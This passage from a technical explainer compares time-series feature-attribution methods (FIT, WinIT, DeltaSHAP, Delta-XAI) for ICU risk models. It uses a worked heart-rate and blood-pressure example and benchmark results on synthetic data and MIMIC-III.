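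If the model receives only the slower heart rate at hour 3, while the blood-pressure score stays at its bad value of 1, it predicts a risk of 0.881. That is further from 0.500 than the previous prediction was, so heart rate scores −0.314. The sign is negative because the old blood-pressure score keeps the partial prediction high, not because the slower heart rate lowered the risk, as a nurse might assume. The slower heart rate did lower the risk, from the 0.924 that the model would have predicted if neither score had changed. Observing nothing new would score −0.516.

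FIT also gives no positive scores when two changes cancel out. Suppose at hour 3 the blood-pressure score recovers to 0 but the heart-rate score worsens to 2. The hidden state is then 4 again and the risk stays at 0.731, so the total shift is zero. FIT scores blood pressure at −0.026 and heart rate at −0.273. Staff who want to know why a patient has not improved despite better blood pressure would learn little from these numbers.

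### Plausible values for what the model does not see

FIT trains a second model, called a generator, to produce plausible values for measurements treated as unobserved, instead of keeping the last value as one might when working by hand. The generator is a recurrent network that reads the patient's record up to the previous hour and outputs a multivariate normal distribution for the next row of measurements. This distribution has a mean for each feature and a full covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together.

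The covariances matter because the values of the hidden features should fit those of the observed ones. If H denotes the hidden features, the standard formula for their expected values given S is

μ_H + Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ stands for the means and Σ for blocks of the covariance matrix. Suppose that the heart-rate and blood-pressure scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A blood-pressure score one unit above its expected value then raises the expected heart-rate score by half a unit.

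Once the generator is trained, the algorithm works through these steps at each hour t:

1. Run the model on the record up to t and up to t−1, and compute the total shift.
2. Run the generator on the record up to t−1 to get a distribution for the new row.
3. Draw values for the hidden features from this distribution, given the observed values of S.
4. Run the model on the row that combines the real and the drawn values.
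5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, average the predictions to get p_S, and subtract the unexplained shift from the total.

These repeated random draws are called Monte Carlo sampling. The results can depend heavily on what the generator has learned. Suppose its training data included many patients whose heart rate rose as their blood pressure dropped. Given the faster heart rate at hour 2, it then assigns equal probability to blood-pressure scores of 0 and 1. The monitoring model predicts a risk of 0.269 for a score of 0 and 0.731 for a score of 1, which averages to 0.500. The unexplained shift is now 0.111, and heart rate scores 0.896 instead of 0.545, even though the patient and the monitoring model are the same. Heart rate scores higher because it helps to predict the drop in blood pressure.

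The credit makes sense if a user wants to know what the new heart rate indicates about the patient, but it is misleading if they want to know which input the model responded to. A feature that the model ignores could score well just by being correlated with one that it uses.

The number of draws also affects the scores. With a single draw in this example, heart rate would score either 0.545 or 1.007. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Tonekaboni and colleagues how many draws they had used and how they had chosen the number. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FIT's successor WinIT, used three draws because more did not significantly improve performance. In the example, there is still a one-in-four chance that all three draws give the same blood-pressure score, and heart rate would then score either 0.545 or 1.007,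 as with a single draw. Euranova's *fit*, a later reimplementation, uses 100 draws by default.

The score also depends on the order of operations. Euranova's documentation describes computing a KL divergence for each draw and then aggregating the divergences. Averaging them would give heart rate a score of 0.776, compared with 0.896 from averaging the predictions first.

The reviewers had further doubts about the generator. A normal distribution suits continuous measurements but not yes/no inputs, which are common in hospital data, because it can produce values such as 0.4 for whether a ventilator is on. A full covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of features. For the 28 vital signs and laboratory results in the mortality experiment, the generator must estimate 406 variances and covariances for every hour. The resulting estimate can fail to be a valid covariance matrix. When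 this happens, Euranova's code adds a little noise to the matrix, up to 20 times. If that does not work, the code uses the identity matrix, which treats the features as unrelated.

### Hiding one measurement or hiding all the others

In the first version of their paper, from March 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues defined a measurement's importance as the change in the prediction if the model had not received it. In the final version, they instead keep the measurement and hide everything else that is new.

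The two definitions can give very different scores. If two sensors report the same blood pressure, hiding one changes nothing, because the generator can infer its value from the other. Neither sensor matters under the first definition, while each can explain the whole change under the final one. The reverse happens if a model raises the risk only when heart rate is high and blood pressure is low. Hiding either measurement cancels the rise, so both score high under the first definition, but each may score close to zero under the final one because neither is enough alone.

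FIT can handle such a case if S contains both features. In the running example, the pair scores 1.007. Doctors could also define groups in advance, such as all measurements of kidney function, or search for the smallest set that explains most of a shift. But 28 features form more than 268 million sets, and one reviewer said a main limitation was that users have to know which ones to try. Another reviewer suggested grouping strongly correlated features.

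### Artificial data with a known answer

Tonekaboni and colleagues first tested FIT on simulated series, where they knew which observations should count as important. They compared it with gradient methods, attention, LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction) and two simpler ways of removing a measurement.

Feature occlusion (FO) replaces one feature's value with a random number and records how much the prediction changes. In Leung and colleagues' experiments, the replacement comes from a uniform distribution, so it may be a value that no patient would have. Augmented feature occlusion (AFO), which Tonekaboni and colleagues added for comparison, draws the replacement from the training data. The value is then realistic for the feature, but not necessarily for the patient. For example, someone in shock may be assigned the blood pressure of a person about to go home. FIT's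 generator reduces this problem by using the patient's own history.

Occlusion also ignores how the prediction has changed. Suppose the scores in the running example have stayed at 1 and 0 for so long that the risk has settled at 0.269. Setting the heart-rate score to 0 for an hour lowers the risk to 0.119, so this form of occlusion attributes 0.150 to heart rate every hour, even though the risk is not changing. FIT attributes zero to heart rate if the unobserved scores keep their last values.

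The simplest dataset, Spike, has three random series with occasional spikes. The label is 0 until the first series spikes and 1 from then on, so each positive example has exactly one correct observation, that series' first spike. A good explainer should rank it above all other observations. The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if all correct observations rank above all others, and about the share of observations that are correct if the ranking is random.

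FIT did well on Spike, but AFO had a higher AUPRC. Leung and colleagues later found the same order in their own runs, with AUPRCs of 0.944 for AFO and 0.803 for FIT. Spike has one sudden event in one series, so it does not require a model of how features vary together, and a typical value from the training data is a good replacement for a spike. In the same runs, both methods almost always ranked the correct spike first within its own series, with average ranks of 1.01 and 1.02. FIT's lower AUPRC therefore probably comes from comparing scores across series, where an unimportant observation in one can outrank the spike in another.

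The State dataset is harder. A hidden process switches between two states, each of which generates the three features differently, and the current state determines which feature drives the label. The correct observations are the ones that cause the label to change, and these are rare. FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.171, while no other method exceeded 0.041. Leung and colleagues again got similar results, and the table shows theirs for FIT and some of the methods it was compared with. DeepLIFT and GradSHAP are related to integrated gradients and compare the input with a reference.

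| Method | Spike: AUPRC | State: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.230 |
| AFO | 0.944 | 0.027 |
| FO | 0.187 | 0.027 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.022 |
| GradSHAP | 0.426 | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.022 |

FIT leads by a wide margin on State partly because of how the test defines a correct answer. An occlusion method that marks the driving feature at every time step has correctly found what the model relies on, but nearly all of these marks count as errors because the label did not change at those time steps. This is the right test for someone who wants to explain a change in risk, but it does not show that the other methods misdescribe the model. Even FIT's 0.171 is far from 1, so it gave many of its highest scores to observations that did not cause a change.

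Switch-Feature extends the idea to three hidden states. In the copy that Kim and colleagues generated for *Delta-XAI*, the process has a 95% chance of staying in its current state at each step, so a state lasts 20 steps on average. The probability of a positive label is the sigmoid of a single feature, which is the first feature in the first state, the second in the second and the third in the third. The average values of these features are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.69, 0.73 and 0.69. A switch therefore changes which feature determines the risk but barely changes the average risk, so the dataset is demanding for a method that works from changes in the prediction. One NeurIPS reviewer nevertheless counted FIT's results on switching data among its main strengths.

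### Removing important values from ICU records

There is no list of correct answers for real patients, so Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the measurements that each method ranked highest and checked how much worse the model performed. If its AUC drops sharply, the removed measurements must have mattered to its performance.

The experiments used two models trained on MIMIC-III. The GRU predicts death within 48 hours, and the other model predicts treatments such as non-invasive ventilation, which supports breathing through a mask. The experiments removed either the measurements with the top 5% of scores across the test set or the 50 highest-scoring measurements of each patient. The first method can remove many measurements from a few patients and none from others.

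Removing a single value would have little effect because the next hour's value is often almost the same, so the researchers replaced the chosen value and all later values of the same feature with the last value before it. For example, if the chosen value is a drop in blood pressure at hour 20, the hour-19 pressure replaces every reading from hour 20 to the end of the record.

FIT did well on mortality and less well on treatments, but even on mortality its lead was not always clear. A reviewer noted that in one comparison in the submitted version, DeepLIFT's result was statistically indistinguishable from FIT's. When Leung and colleagues repeated the mortality test with a model whose AUC was 0.81, DeepLIFT fell far behind FIT, but the occlusion methods came close.

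| Method | AUC drop, top 5% of all scores | AUC drop, top 50 per patient |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| AFO | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| FO | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| GradSHAP | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.021 | 0.020 |

The standard deviations in the last column are about 0.007 for FIT, AFO and FO, as large as the difference between the methods. On these records, using a trained generator was not convincingly better than drawing random values from the training data when 50 measurements were removed per patient.

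The way of removing values also favours methods that choose early hours, because each choice overwrites more values. In a 48-hour record, choosing a value at hour 5 overwrites 44 values, while choosing one at hour 45 overwrites only four. Leung and colleagues found that integrated gradients tend to choose late hours. When they overwrote a feature only until its real value changed substantially, the ranking of the gradient and removal methods shifted.

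A more basic problem is that the test measures how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive once the chosen values are removed, rather than examining changes in risk. A measurement could fully explain a jump in risk at hour 12 but have no effect on that separation because the patient recovered by hour 20. Several reviewers also wanted a clinical check and suggested going through examples with doctors, as Hardt and colleagues had done in their study of alerts.

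### What FIT provides and what it leaves out

FIT works with any model that outputs probabilities, including neural networks and collections of decision trees. According to the project's code page, *time series explainability*, users need to supply a trained prediction model and training data for the generator. Because the generator learns only how patients' measurements develop, a hospital that buys a closed model could in principle train a generator on its own records. FIT is also an online explainer: it uses no data from after the hour it explains, so the scores for that hour do not change when later measurements arrive. A single score can cover several possible diagnoses because KL divergence compares whole distributions.

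The generator makes explanations slower. With 28 features and 100 draws per feature, FIT needs 2,800 predictions on rows that contain some generated values for every hour it explains. Many of these can run in parallel, but Kim and colleagues argue in *DeltaSHAP* that methods relying on such generators are impractical when staff need an answer quickly. In their later *Delta-XAI* benchmark, FIT also scored near the bottom when they removed the inputs it had ranked highest.

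Kim and colleagues' other objection is that FIT gives the size of a contribution without its direction. The original code also offers mean absolute deviation as an alternative to KL divergence. This puts the scores on the same scale as the risk, but still doesn't give a direction. In the running example, blood pressure would score 0.503 and heart rate 0.150 at hour 2, for a prediction change of 0.612. A display could show the direction by including the partial predictions that FIT already computes. "With only the new blood pressure, the risk would be 62%" is also easier to understand than a score of 0.980 nats.

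Partial predictions would not help FIT credit measurements from earlier hours, because FIT scores only the newest ones. One reviewer gave the example of a model that changes its prediction only if the same feature equals 1 at two successive steps. The first 1 doesn't change the prediction when it arrives, so it gets no credit. The second 1 changes the prediction and gets all the credit, although the first was just as necessary. In the running example, FIT likewise adds the 0.291 to the scores of hour 2, although it comes from the heart rate at hour 1.

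This gap is serious in medicine because a drug may barely affect the predicted risk in the hour a nurse gives it but matter a great deal by the evening. The meta-reviewer who recommended accepting Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper asked them to address delayed effects. Leung and colleagues later changed Spike so that the label follows the spike by two steps, and FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 to 0.002.

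## How does WinIT credit a measurement whose effect comes later?

FIT misses a delayed spike because it scores a measurement only when it arrives, before the prediction has moved. WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) also considers the measurement's effect on later predictions. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (Rooke, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at a workshop, and Leung and colleagues revised it under the same title for the ICLR conference in 2023. The two versions calculate scores differently.

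A treatment can affect the prediction before it affects the patient. A drug may take until evening to work, but a model that predicts death within 48 hours can change its estimate as soon as the drug appears in the record. One reviewer of FIT said that Tonekaboni and colleagues had avoided part of the problem by predicting so far ahead. But the prediction lags when the hidden state builds up over several hours, as in the running example, or when a measurement means little until a later one confirms it.

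To measure such a lag, one could replace an old measurement and see how much the current prediction changes. In hospital records, the prediction often changes little because later values repeat the old one. Suppose nobody measures anything in hour 3 of the running example, so the model receives the hour-2 scores again and the predicted risk rises to 0.924. Replacing the hour-2 blood-pressure score with 0 lowers the risk only to 0.818, because the copy in hour 3 remains. Replacing both scores with 0 lowers it to 0.378.

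### Removing a stretch of values

WinIT therefore removes a feature's values over a whole stretch of time. In the revised version, the importance of feature S over steps a to b, for the prediction at step b, is

i(S, a, b) = |p_b − p_b(without S from a to b)|

where p_b is the actual predicted risk. For the second term, a generator supplies new values of S from step a to step b, while all other features keep their real values. The contribution of the single measurement at step a is the difference between removing the whole stretch and removing everything except its first value:

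I(S, a, b) = i(S, a, b) − i(S, a+1, b)

When a and b are the same step, there is nothing left to subtract, and the contribution is simply the effect of removing the newest value. The final score is the average over the predictions in a forward window of N steps:

score(S, a) = (1/N) × [I(S, a, a) + I(S, a, a+1) + … + I(S, a, a+N−1)]

Near the end of a record, fewer than N predictions remain, and the average covers only those.

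In the forward-filled example, removing both blood-pressure scores changes the hour-3 risk by 0.547. If the generator repeats a feature's last value, removing only the copy changes nothing. WinIT then gives the real measurement from hour 2 the full 0.547 and the copy zero, as a doctor would want.

For any one prediction, the contributions of a feature's recent values sum to the effect of removing all of them. If the current hour is 10, the contributions from hours 8, 9 and 10 sum to i(S, 8, 10), because the terms in between cancel. However, the effects of different features need not sum to anything meaningful, so WinIT does not satisfy completeness. The final scores need not add up even within one feature, because they average over different predictions.

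The formula removes the latest value first and works backwards, and this order matters when readings have overlapping effects. Suppose a model raises the risk if blood pressure was low at any time in the last few hours, and a patient has two low readings in a row. Removing the second doesn't change the risk because the first is enough to raise it, so the first gets all the credit.

Suppose the model raises the risk only after two low readings in a row. A reviewer had used this kind of case against FIT, which gives the first reading no credit. WinIT does not necessarily do better. If the generator replaces the second reading with a normal pressure, removing that reading alone brings the risk back down. Removing the first one as well changes nothing, so the first reading again gets no credit. If the generator repeats the low value instead, the first reading gets all the credit. A Shapley calculation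 with normal pressure as the reference would average over both orders of removal and give each reading half.

### The running example

The example uses only the probability of the event. Leung and colleagues sum the absolute differences over all outcomes, which would double every amount for a yes/no prediction.

At hour 2, the generator has only the hour-1 scores of 1 for heart rate and 0 for blood pressure. Suppose it predicts that they will stay the same. Without the new blood-pressure score, the risk would be 0.269 instead of 0.731, a difference of 0.462. Without the new heart-rate score, the risk would be 0.622, a difference of 0.109. Unlike FIT's scores, these differences do not include the rise that would have happened anyway, because each one compares two risks at hour 2.

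For the effect of the hour-2 blood pressure on hour 3, the calculation takes two steps:

1. Remove the blood-pressure scores of hours 2 and 3. The generator inserts two zeros, and the hour-3 risk becomes 0.269 instead of 0.500. The difference is 0.231.
2. Remove only the score of hour 3 and subtract the resulting difference from 0.231.

The second step depends on which value the generator inserts after a bad reading. If it inserts zero, which is what staff actually measured, the risk doesn't change and the hour-2 reading keeps all of the 0.231. If it repeats the last value and inserts another 1, the risk becomes 0.881. That is 0.381 above the actual 0.500, so the hour-2 reading gets 0.231 − 0.381 = −0.150.

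The table shows both cases for a window of two hours. For heart rate, returning means going back to a score of 1.

| Hour-2 reading | Effect on hour 2 | Effect on hour 3, generator returns | Average | Effect on hour 3, generator repeats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.462 | 0.231 | 0.347 | −0.150 | 0.156 |
| Heart rate | 0.109 | 0.062 | 0.085 | −0.060 | 0.024 |

The negative value does not mean that the drop in blood pressure lowered the risk an hour later. Half of the drop's effect on the hidden state was still present at hour 3 and kept the risk up. The sign comes from the absolute values in the formula. The drop at hour 2 and the recovery at hour 3 pushed the risk in opposite directions, so removing both moves the prediction less than removing only the recovery. Without the absolute values, the same calculation would give +0.612 to the drop and −0.381 to the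 recovery, and these still add up to 0.231. (The 0.612 matches the earlier rise in risk only by coincidence.)

Even with signs, though, the credit for the drop would depend on the generator. For the same patient and monitoring model, it would be 0.612 if the generator repeats the last value and 0.231 if it returns to zero. Only the second generator predicts the recovery at hour 3. That recovery is a surprise and deserves its own credit if blood pressure normally stays where it is, but it is expected if a drop normally passes within an hour.

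Neither generator is right for every record. Repeating the last value gave the sensible answer when hour 3 was a copy, because a generator that returned to zero would have credited the copy with 0.302. Returning to zero looks better when staff measured an actual recovery. A generator trained on forward-filled data will probably learn that laboratory results mostly repeat, since most of its training values for them are copies. A real change in a laboratory result after a long run of copies is then likely to produce negative scores like those in the table.

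### A separate generator for each feature

FIT hides every feature except the one being examined, so its generator has to produce plausible values for many features at once. Before adding the window, Rooke and colleagues reversed this by hiding only the examined feature, a step they called Inverse FIT. This is much faster because the generator produces only one feature. On the Spike dataset, Inverse FIT took 71 seconds and FIT took 395 seconds, with similar accuracy. Adding a window of eight steps raised the time to 449 seconds.

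In the workshop version, the generator used the other features' values at the same time step. In the revised version, each feature's generator uses the patient's full history, but only up to the step before the removal. This helps with duplicate blood-pressure sensors because the generator cannot reconstruct one sensor's reading from the other's at the same step, so each sensor gets credit for its own effect on the model.

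A drawback is that the generated values may not fit the real ones around them. One blood pressure sensor might show a collapse while the other shows a normal value, or a rapid heart rate might appear next to a blood pressure generated from earlier, stable readings. These inputs are out of distribution, so the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it uses ordinary records.

Keeping the other features at their real values removes one weakness of FIT, because a feature that the model ignores then always scores exactly zero, even if it correlates closely with a feature that the model uses.

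The number of model runs WinIT needs grows in proportion to the length of the window. With 28 features, a ten-hour window and the three random draws that Leung and colleagues use, explaining one hour's prediction takes 840 runs of the monitoring model. WinIT also requires training 28 generators, each of which must produce believable values up to ten hours ahead. In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues criticize both FIT and WinIT for requiring too much computation and for not showing whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. WinIT can produce negative scores, but as the example shows, a negative score does not mean that the measurement lowered the risk.

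### The influence of a measurement and the cause of a change

WinIT compares each prediction with what the model would have predicted at the same hour without certain values. It never uses the previous prediction, whereas FIT starts from the difference between two successive predictions. WinIT's result is the average influence of a measurement over the next N predictions, which can be large even when the predicted risk has not changed.

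Feature occlusion has the same trait. If the generator predicts that the heart-rate score will fall from 1 to 0.5 for the patient whose risk has settled at 0.269, each new reading of 1 has an immediate effect of 0.087. This helps explain what keeps the risk from falling, but not what has changed in the last hour.

The two questions can have answers with opposite signs. At hour 3 of the running example, the earlier drop in blood pressure still raises the risk, but its influence has faded since hour 2, which is the main reason the risk fell. With the generator that returns to earlier values, WinIT assigns the drop 0.462 at hour 2 and 0.231 at hour 3. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.231, which is the entire prediction change. The match is exact because the risk without the drop would have been 0.269 at both hours. This does not hold in general, and adding heart rate's difference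 of −0.046 would make the total larger in size than the prediction change.

WinIT thus calculates the values needed to explain a change but then averages them into a single number. A formula in *Delta-XAI* keeps them separate by subtracting an older measurement's credit in the earlier prediction from its credit in the later one. Kim and colleagues describe WinIT's attributions as static because of the averaging. To include WinIT in their comparison, they apply it to the difference between two model outputs rather than to a single output. They could report results for predictions six hours apart but not 24, because of limits in WinIT's generator.

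Averaging also hides when a measurement mattered. A reading that raises the risk by 0.10 in each of ten hours gets the same score as one that raises it by 1.00 in a single hour and then has no effect. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* instead splits each attribution into a part for the feature's content and a part for its position in the series, so clinicians can see which changes matter at each point before sepsis develops.

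### Waiting for the later predictions

In live use, the forward window delays the final score. With hourly updates and a window of ten, a measurement's final score is available nine hours after the measurement arrives. Until then, one can average over the predictions made so far, but the score keeps changing. In the running example, blood pressure scores 0.462 at hour 2, and an hour later the same reading scores 0.347 or 0.156, depending on the generator. By contrast, with the time derivatives that Hardt and colleagues tested for alerts, a result keeps the weight it got on arrival.

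The partial averages also make old and new measurements hard to compare. Suppose two readings each raise the risk by 0.50 for one hour only. The one that has just arrived scores 0.50, while the one from this morning scores 0.05 because its effect is averaged over ten predictions, nine of which it didn't change. A screen that ranks measurements by these scores would favour the newest ones for no clinical reason. The same bias affects measurements near the end of a completed record.

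A hospital could avoid both problems by skipping the average. For the current prediction at hour b, it would show the contributions I(S, a, b) from each of the last N hours. These need no future data, and they separate the effect of this hour's blood pressure from that of the reading three hours ago. Rooke and colleagues originally described the window as looking back from a prediction, and combined the results afterwards because their tests required one score per measurement. The display would explain the current level of risk, but the hospital would still have to compare it with the display from an hour earlier to explain why the risk had changed.

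### A spike two steps before its effect

Rooke and colleagues created the Delayed Spike dataset to test FIT's weakness with delayed effects. The label changes two steps after the first series spikes, rather than immediately. The spike is still the only observation a method should mark as important, so a method that marks the time of the label change is wrong.

WinIT reached an AUPRC of 0.996 in the revised experiments, compared with 0.002 for FIT. When only one observation is correct, AUPRC is 1 if that observation ranks first and 1/(2r) if it has a lower rank r, so a correct observation ranked second scores only 0.25. An average of 0.996 therefore means that WinIT ranked the correct spike first in more than 99% of the series.

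FIT instead credits every feature at the step where the label changes. In images of its scores, this appears as a bright column across all three series.

The dataset is easier for methods that look at the whole input. Leung and colleagues report that gradient methods and Dynamask, a whole-sequence explainer, also handle the delay, although integrated gradients highlight later spikes that no longer affect the label. WinIT's near-perfect score shows that the window fixes a specific fault in FIT, but it gives little reason to prefer WinIT to methods that never had that fault. Rooke and colleagues found that their version of WinIT sometimes failed on the original Spike data when several spikes were close together.

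The delay is exactly two steps in every example, so the window must cover the current step and the two after it to capture the effect. Performance therefore improves sharply as the window size N increases from 1 to 3, then stays about the same up to 10. Longer windows don't reduce performance here because the label stays at 1 once it has changed, so the spike keeps influencing every later prediction. If the effect lasted only one step, each extra step in the window would dilute the average.

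On the State data, where a hidden process determines which feature drives the label, WinIT has an AUPRC of 0.260, compared with 0.230 for FIT and 0.278 for Dynamask. Dynamask gives many observations the same score, so its result depends heavily on how ties are handled. WinIT improves modestly on FIT, as one would expect on data whose labels depend on the current state instead of a fixed delay.

### Removing measurements from ICU records

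In the MIMIC-III mortality test, removing the 5% of measurements that WinIT ranked highest across the test set lowered the model's AUC by 0.098, compared with 0.068 for Dynamask's ranking and 0.066 for FIT's. Leung and colleagues also measured the average change in the model's predictions, which does not depend on whether patients lived or died. WinIT's lead over Dynamask was 15% by this measure, compared with 44% by the drop in AUC.

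The workshop paper reported a much larger advantage over FIT, a factor of 2.47 compared with about 1.5 in the revised results. WinIT's figure barely changed, from 0.094 to 0.098, while FIT's rose from 0.038 to 0.066. The experiments used the same database and the same kind of task, so such comparisons evidently depend heavily on details of the models and generators.

It is also unclear how much of WinIT's lead comes from delayed effects. In the workshop experiments, longer windows of up to 15 hours helped in the test that targeted the top 5% of measurements. When the researchers removed each patient's top 50 measurements, WinIT still beat the other methods, but window length made no difference. Its advantage in that test probably came from its new definition of importance, which is based on the effect of removing a measurement rather than keeping only that one. In the revised experiments,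 longer windows did help in the top-50 test until the benefit levelled off.

The test also suits WinIT's definition, because removing a value that affects many predictions is likely to change the AUC. WinIT's lead is therefore good evidence that it finds influential measurements, but weaker evidence that it explains why a patient's predicted risk has just gone up.

Leung and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the score. The results below use the removal rule that stops overwriting a feature once its real value changes substantially.

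| Measure of the effect | Combined over the window by | AUC drop, top 5% of all scores | AUC drop, top 50 per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | Mean | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| KL divergence | Mean | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Mean | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Prediction difference | Maximum | 0.066 | 0.063 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is related to KL divergence but gives the same result whichever distribution comes first. The first three rows differ by less than their standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.008, so the tests are not a strong reason to abandon KL divergence. Still, the prediction difference has a practical advantage, because a change of 0.10 means ten percentage points of risk whether the risk started at 5% or 50%.

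The choice between mean and maximum matters more. The workshop version kept the largest absolute contribution; the rationale was that important effects are rare and an average would obscure them. The revised version uses the mean, which performed better. Leung and colleagues suggest that a measurement that matters for several predictions is more important than one that matters for a single prediction. This makes sense for ranking the measurements in a finished record. For an alert, staff may only want to understand a single jump, which the maximum would preserve.

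WinIT's results followed a similar pattern with three other network designs: an LSTM, a three-layer GRU and a convolutional network. *WinTSR* (2024), which introduced a later windowed method, criticises work in this field for testing explanations on simple models such as LSTMs and GRUs instead of recent designs. Including the convolutional network partly addresses this criticism, but that network was the weakest predictor, with an AUC of 0.746 compared with about 0.80 for the LSTM and GRU.

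Leung and colleagues name two limitations. Users have to choose the window length themselves. Running time grows in proportion to that length, so trying several is practical, and on MIMIC-III many lengths gave similar results. But a hospital has no correct answers to tune the length against, and different measurements may need different windows, since a heart rate can lose its relevance within an hour while a creatinine result may matter all day.

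The other limitation is that WinIT scores each measurement separately and cannot identify a pattern across several of them. For example, if a patient's blood pressure falls steadily for six hours, a good generator will predict the continued fall once it is under way and replace the removed readings with values close to the real ones. The later readings then receive scores near zero, even if the steady fall drives the model's prediction. Leung and colleagues hope to develop explanations that identify such trends directly.

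## How can a change in risk be divided into signed parts that add up to it?

When a patient's risk rises by 61 percentage points, staff might want a list such as "blood pressure +41, heart rate +20", with entries that add up to the rise. FIT and WinIT scores neither add up to the change nor show its direction. Kim and colleagues developed two methods that produce signed contributions with a fixed total. DeltaSHAP, presented at a 2025 workshop, uses Shapley values and needs only the model's predictions. SWING, part of their Delta-XAI framework (ICLR 2026), extends integrated gradients, so it needs access to the network.

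### Switching on the new measurements one at a time

DeltaSHAP first builds a record in which the current hour has no new measurements. It leaves the earlier rows of the look-back window unchanged and fills in each feature in the newest row with its last known value. It then compares the model's prediction for this forward-filled record with its prediction for the actual record. The difference, Δ, is the amount to divide among the new measurements.

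DeltaSHAP calculates a Shapley value for each new measurement by averaging how much the predicted risk changes when that measurement is added, over different orders of adding the new measurements. It leaves out features without a new measurement, so it doesn't attribute a rise in risk in the evening to a lactate result from the morning.

In the running example at hour 2, the forward-filled scores are 1 for heart rate and 0 for blood pressure, and the model predicts a risk of 0.182. With two new measurements, only two orders are possible.

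| Order | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 0.087 | 0.462 | 0.549 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.109 | 0.440 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.451 | 0.549 |

Heart rate contributes more when it comes second, because the drop in blood pressure has already moved the model to a steeper part of the sigmoid. Averaging over orders removes the dependence on arrival order that affected Hardt and colleagues' time derivatives.

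Averaging also helps in the two cases where one of FIT's definitions of importance failed. With duplicate blood-pressure sensors, or a model that reacts only when heart rate and blood pressure are both abnormal, averaging gives each measurement half the credit.

The exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the new measurements. Eight new vital signs form 256 subsets, but 20 new values form more than a million. DeltaSHAP therefore samples 25 random orders in which to add the measurements. For eight measurements this takes at most 177 different model runs, so sampling saves little in an ordinary hour but a great deal when many laboratory results arrive together. The result depends somewhat on which orders are drawn. If heart rate came first in 15 of the 25 orders, for example, it would receive 0.095 instead of 0.098.

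### A correction that changes almost nothing

After sampling, Kim and colleagues rescale the estimates so that they add up to Δ:

φ_j = φ̂_j × Δ / Σ_k φ̂_k

where φ̂_j is the average contribution of feature j over the sampled orders. They describe this as a way to reduce sampling error, but the table shows why there is nothing to correct. Both orders already add up to 0.549. With three new measurements A, B and C, one order gives

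[v(A) − v(none)] + [v(A, B) − v(A)] + [v(A, B, C) − v(A, B)] = v(A, B, C) − v(none) = Δ

and the intermediate predictions cancel in every other order too. The average of any number of orders therefore also adds up to Δ, and the rescaling factor is 1 apart from rounding errors in the computer. Sampling error affects how much of the total each measurement gets, which a common factor cannot repair. The step could even do harm when positive and negative contributions cancel almost exactly, because the factor is then one tiny number divided by another.

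Their ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, is consistent with this. Without the rescaling, all six performance scores on MIMIC-III stayed the same to the last digit. Kim and colleagues explain this result by saying that rescaling preserves the ranking of the features. It does, but rescaling by a factor of 1 also leaves the values unchanged.

The ablation also suggests that averaging over many orders adds little. DeltaSHAP scored 22.6 with 25 orders and 22.1 with a single random order on a measure of how much the prediction moves when the highest-ranked measurements are removed. The score fell to 8.5 when absent measurements were replaced with zeros instead of being forward-filled with their last values. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from forward-filling rather than from averaging. However, the test favours forward-filling because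 it also replaces the measurements it removes with their last values.

### The total is not the change on the screen

The contributions of 0.098 and 0.451 add up to 0.549, but the displayed risk rose by 0.612. DeltaSHAP leaves out the same 0.063 as temporal integrated gradients because both compare the patient's record with a forward-filled one at the same hour.

Kim and colleagues describe Δ as the difference between predictions at consecutive time steps. This is true only if the forward-filled prediction equals the previous one. These predictions can differ because of delayed effects and because the oldest hour has left the look-back window. DeltaSHAP compares two records that cover the same hours, so a measurement that has left the window does not affect Δ.

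At hour 3, DeltaSHAP assigns −0.083 to the slower heart rate and −0.341 to the recovered blood pressure. As with temporal integrated gradients, the total of −0.424 is a much larger fall than the displayed 0.231.

DeltaSHAP's signs are still an improvement over FIT. In the earlier case, blood pressure recovers at hour 3 but the heart-rate score worsens to 2, so the risk stays at 0.731. FIT gave both measurements negative scores. DeltaSHAP gives heart rate +0.069 and blood pressure −0.262, which correctly shows that heart rate raised the risk and blood pressure lowered it. But the two numbers add up to −0.193, and staff would see them next to a risk that has not changed.

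A hospital could close the gap by adding a line for the change that would have happened without new measurements. At hour 2, the list would then be 0.063 for earlier data, 0.098 for heart rate and 0.451 for blood pressure, which add up to 0.612. This needs no further model runs, since the forward-filled prediction and the previous one are already available. But the extra line would not show which earlier measurements were responsible, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaSHAP may miss delayed effects.

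Some models take as input a flag showing whether each value was actually measured. If DeltaSHAP switches the flag off together with the value, a repeat test with an unchanged result can receive credit, because the flag alone may change the prediction; if the flag stays on, the result receives exactly zero. Kim and colleagues recommend handling missing values the way the model was built to handle them, which here would mean switching the flag off. Staff might then see that ordering the test raised the predicted risk, which is useful to know but easy to mistake for a finding about the patient.

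### Treating two predictions as one function

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues explain the displayed change itself. They define a new function, which they call a wrapper:

g(X) = f(window ending at T2) − f(window ending at T1)

f is the monitoring model, T1 is the earlier time step, T2 is the later one, and X is the stretch of the record that covers both windows. The gap between T1 and T2 must be shorter than a window so that the two windows overlap. With a 48-hour window and hourly updates, X has 49 rows. The model uses the oldest row only for the earlier prediction, the newest row only for the later one, and the other 47 rows for both.

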